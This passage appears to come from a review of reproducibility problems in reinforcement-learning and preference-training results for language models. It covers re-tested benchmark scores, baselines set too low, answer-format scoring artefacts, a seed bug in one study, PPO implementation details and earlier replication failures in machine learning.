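| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Both groups found that Open-RS3 scores about the same as its starting model. Its reported score equals 14 correct answers out of 30, as a single run might give, but such a run would be 3.7 standard deviations above the average Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, so a lucky seed is unlikely to be the whole explanation. DeepScaleR kept a lead of 7 to 8 points over the starting model. The groups disagree about STILL-3's gain on this contest but agree more closely on its average gain over six benchmarks, which they measured at 1.9 and 1.3 points.

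Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR was the only robust success among the models trained from this checkpoint. That conclusion may be too strict, because they compare the models' average gains with the spread of the starting model's single runs, and averages of ten runs vary much less. FastCurl, which they describe as a modest improvement, scores within 0.1 points of DeepScaleR on the six-benchmark average.

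Tu and colleagues compare 14 reported scores with their own measurements. The reported score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. The average difference was 2.2 points, and half of the total came from Open-RS3. On AIME 2024, six of the seven reported scores were higher.

Tu and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to developers averaging over 64 attempts, but averaging only makes a score less noisy and does not raise its expected value. They also averaged their own scores, over 32 attempts. The gaps must have other causes, such as different prompts, length limits or answer checkers.

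Their results also show that RL can produce larger gains. Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a much longer RL run, scored 10.7 points higher than that model on the six-benchmark average. The failure of several short runs is therefore not evidence that RL cannot improve the model.

### Is supervised fine-tuning more reliable?

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that SFT gives larger and more general gains than RL. The table shows their results for models built on Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over their six benchmarks.

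| Model | Training | Starting score | Final score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | RL from the base model | 25.6 | 37.7 | 12.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL from the base model | 25.6 | 43.0 | 17.4 |
| s1.1 | SFT from the chat model | 37.2 | 44.3 | 7.1 |
| Bespoke Stratos | SFT from the chat model | 37.2 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| OpenThinker | SFT from the chat model | 37.2 | 51.6 | 14.4 |
| OpenThinker2 | SFT from the chat model | 37.2 | 57.2 | 20.0 |

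The SFT models scored higher after training, but they also scored higher before it, and the two groups' gains overlap. The SFT models also learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, while the RL models learned from their own attempts. The comparison shows that imitating a strong model works well, but it doesn't show that SFT is the better algorithm. The paper also lists Eurus2 Prime as an SFT model, although its developers trained it with RL after SFT.

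There is stronger evidence that some RL gains do not generalize. LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 and 7.3 points above it on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 0.9 points below the base model and Oat-Zero 0.1 points above it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of RL with automatic answer checking, warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

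### Baselines that are too low

A gain can also look too large because the starting model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models and compared the starting models' reported scores with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was well below the comparison figure. In several, even the trained model scored below the comparison figure for its starting model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the low scores came from unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures, length limits and methods of extracting answers.

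One of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, about wind pressure on a sail. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. The table shows how the gain depends on the baseline. Every row except the last gives scores for the untrained model.

| Baseline | Score | Gain to 72.8% |
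|---|---|---|
| As Wang and colleagues measured it | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| With four standard worked examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 23.0 |
| As Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it | 51.7 | 21.1 |
| With the training problem as a worked example | 59.0 | 13.8 |
| As Tu and colleagues measured it | 66.7 | 6.1 |
| After RL that rewards only a readable answer | 65.4 | 7.4 |

The rows that use another group's baseline are valid only if the trained model would have scored about the same in that group's setup. A better setup might raise both scores equally and leave the gain unchanged. Results for Oat-Zero-1.5B, which started from the same base model, suggest that trained models are less sensitive to the setup than base models are. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured Oat-Zero at 73.5% and Tu and colleagues at 74.2%, but their scores for the base model differ by 15 points. Oat-Zero's gain is therefore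 21.8 points in the first setup and 7.5 in the second.

The remaining rows come from Wang and colleagues, so they do not have this problem. The untrained model gained 23 of the 36.8 points when its prompt included the training problem and its solution. Training with a reward for any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong, gained 29.4. The other 7.4 points are better evidence that correctness mattered, although the paper reports the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, which favours trained models over the untrained one.

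Wang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each response contained the correct answer in any format. It scored the starting model at 35.8%, almost the same as the original 36.0%. The starting model therefore lost points under the original prompt because it produced fewer correct answers, not simply because the checker overlooked correct ones.

*Spurious Rewards* was another of the seven papers. With a starting score of 64.3% instead of 49.4%, its gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4. The closest its team came to a reply was *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, which acknowledges that baselines vary with the prompt and reports that the main results hold under several prompts. The ICML 2026 abstract by Shao and colleagues still gives the gain as 21.4 points.

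This criticism is strongest against the idea that RL taught these models new mathematics. Training may still have helped, since a model that answers well under an ordinary prompt is more useful than one that needs a carefully chosen prompt.

### Correct answers in the wrong place

Scoring the same stored responses twice avoids the problem of mixed setups. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did this for released models and their base models. Many scoring programs look first, or only, for an answer inside a LaTeX box, a piece of markup that mathematics training often requires. Lyu compared several such programs with one that also accepts an answer stated in ordinary text. If the usual program reports a gain $g_{\mathrm{rep}}$ and the broader one a gain $g_{\mathrm{fix}}$, the share due to format is

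$$\frac{g_{\mathrm{rep}}-g_{\mathrm{fix}}}{g_{\mathrm{rep}}}.$$

On 500 science questions, one scoring program measured a gain of 30.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B after RL, while the broader program measured 9.8. The format share, meaning the fraction of the gain that disappears under the broader program, is 68%. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, switching to the broader program reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, for a pooled format share of 82%. The share was 77% when the programs were replaced by language models that read the answers without knowing which model had written them.

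The 82% covers only comparisons in which the usual program reported a clear gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%. However, almost none of the gain was due to format in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and trained models put nearly all their readable answers in boxes, so programs that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Better answer reading would therefore remove most of the reported gain on some tests and very little on others.

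### A seed that never reached the data

Re-testing a finished model cannot reveal a mistake in its training code. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports one such mistake, which Li found in the OXRL experiments.

Li had trained each method several times with different seeds to measure the noise between runs. When training starts from a pretrained model, the seed mainly changes the order of the examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler component sets that order, and it uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another value. Li's program did not pass one, so all runs of a method used the same examples in the same order and usually produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

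Such a bug makes results look more reliable than they are. A standard deviation of zero suggests that even a tiny difference between methods is real, when in fact there has been only one independent run of each. Li fixed the code and repeated five methods at 1.5B:

| Method | Original score | Scores with three working seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 |
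| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 |

The methods' average scores are in the same order as the original scores, but the gaps between them changed. IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2, and SimPO's score fell by nearly 5 points on average.

Li's standard deviations for these reruns are also slightly too small, because the calculation divides by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one. For DPO, the usual formula gives 0.75 points instead of 0.61. At 3B, where DPO's two runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, it gives 2.8 points instead of 2.0.

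The correction does not cover the whole study. At 7B, the main results for SFT, DPO and SimPO still show no variation between seeds, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is based on one independent run of each. Li may have carried over the old runs at 3B, because the DPO and SimPO scores listed under seed 42 match the original scores exactly, which did not happen for any method at 1.5B.

The comparison of DPO with 19 variants contains another inconsistency. Li writes that, because of the sampler, 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with byte-identical training losses across all five seeds. If the trained models were also identical, their GSM8K scores should be too, because the test always takes the most probable next token. But the paper reports a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for each of the 20 loss functions.

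The scores may come from corrected runs and the description of the training losses from earlier ones. The averages support this. In the comparison of variants, SimPO averages 38.2%, close to the 38.7% of the corrected runs and far from the original 43.4%. DPO averages 49.8%, also closer to its corrected average (49.1%) than to its original score (51.2%). If this explanation is right, the significance tests remain usable, whereas they would have counted one training run as five if the seeds had not worked.

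Researchers can catch this kind of bug by training the same method with two seeds and confirming that the order of examples and the training losses differ.

### Details that make PPO work

PPO leaves more room for such mistakes because it coordinates several models and generates text during training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details that a reproduction has to get right.

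Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a response and to pad short responses to a common length. Training code normally ignores padding, so it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Evaluators might then blame the algorithm for the long responses.

Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO divides a token's current probability by its probability when the model generated it. Before the first update this ratio should be exactly 1, but with dropout the two calculations switch off different parts of the network. If the probability were 0.50 at generation and 0.40 when recalculated, the ratio would be 0.8, as if the token had become a fifth less likely, although the model had not changed. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

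The program must also read the reward at the right token. The reward model outputs a score after each token, but its training used only the score at the end of the summary. In one example, the final score was 0.65, while the score three tokens earlier was −3.93. If the program cut off a response and used its last score, PPO would learn from a score that the reward model was never trained to give.

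Papers do not always describe these details correctly. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's paper and code gave different starting scales for part of the reward model, so a team working only from the paper would not have reproduced OpenAI's implementation.

With these details in place, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds and one learning rate throughout. Summary quality rose with model size, as OpenAI had found, and the two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This replicates the trend with size, but the larger models' win doesn't show that the new PPO code is better than OpenAI's.

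Lambert notes that public programs for preference training still differ in how they initialize PPO's value model and in whether they adjust the KL penalty during training. Two studies that report results for "PPO" may therefore have run different procedures. A failed replication of a PPO result is weak evidence against the algorithm until someone has ruled out such differences.

### Earlier replications in machine learning

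Other areas of machine learning have had similar problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues tested algorithms that learn to control simulated robots. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. Different implementations of the same algorithm also gave very different results.

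In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues studied a question closer to the one about DPO's variants. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images by training one network to fool another, and researchers had proposed many new losses for them. When Lucic and colleagues ran a large search over settings for every method, most methods reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found much the same for methods that place similar images close together in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Papers had reported large gains over losses from more than a decade earlier, but the gains were small when every loss was tested with the same network and a careful search over settings.

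The comparisons of GANs and image losses are better precedents for offline preference training, where researchers have also proposed many losses and tested them on a few shared benchmarks. Those comparisons give some reason to expect a new variant's lead to shrink under equal tuning. The work on simulated robots is a better precedent for PPO, where random seeds and code differences affect results more.

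These precedents are imperfect because the researchers retrained every method, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues and Tu and colleagues re-tested finished models. Re-testing can show that a reported score was wrong but not how an algorithm would perform with better training. The closest equivalent for DPO's variants is the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which did find a sizeable advantage for pairwise losses on an 8-billion-parameter model. Preference training also starts from a capable model, which accounts for much of the final score, so the choice of loss may matter less than it does in GANs, which usually learn from scratch.

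Researchers also don't choose which results to re-test at random. Chandak and colleagues selected popular papers, and surprising results tend to become popular. Such results are often partly luck, like the best of many tuning runs, so they should shrink on average when re-tested, even if everyone measured honestly. Doubtful results may also attract more re-tests, and failed replications may be easier to publish than successful ones. Both effects would make the known failure rate higher than the rate for the field as a whole.

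Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. Outsiders can re-test a model only if its developers release it, so weak results from unreleased models may escape scrutiny. Two groups could find the error in Open-RS3's score because its developers had released the model. Choosing papers at random, including those whose developers released nothing, and retraining their methods and baselines would give a better estimate of the failure rate.
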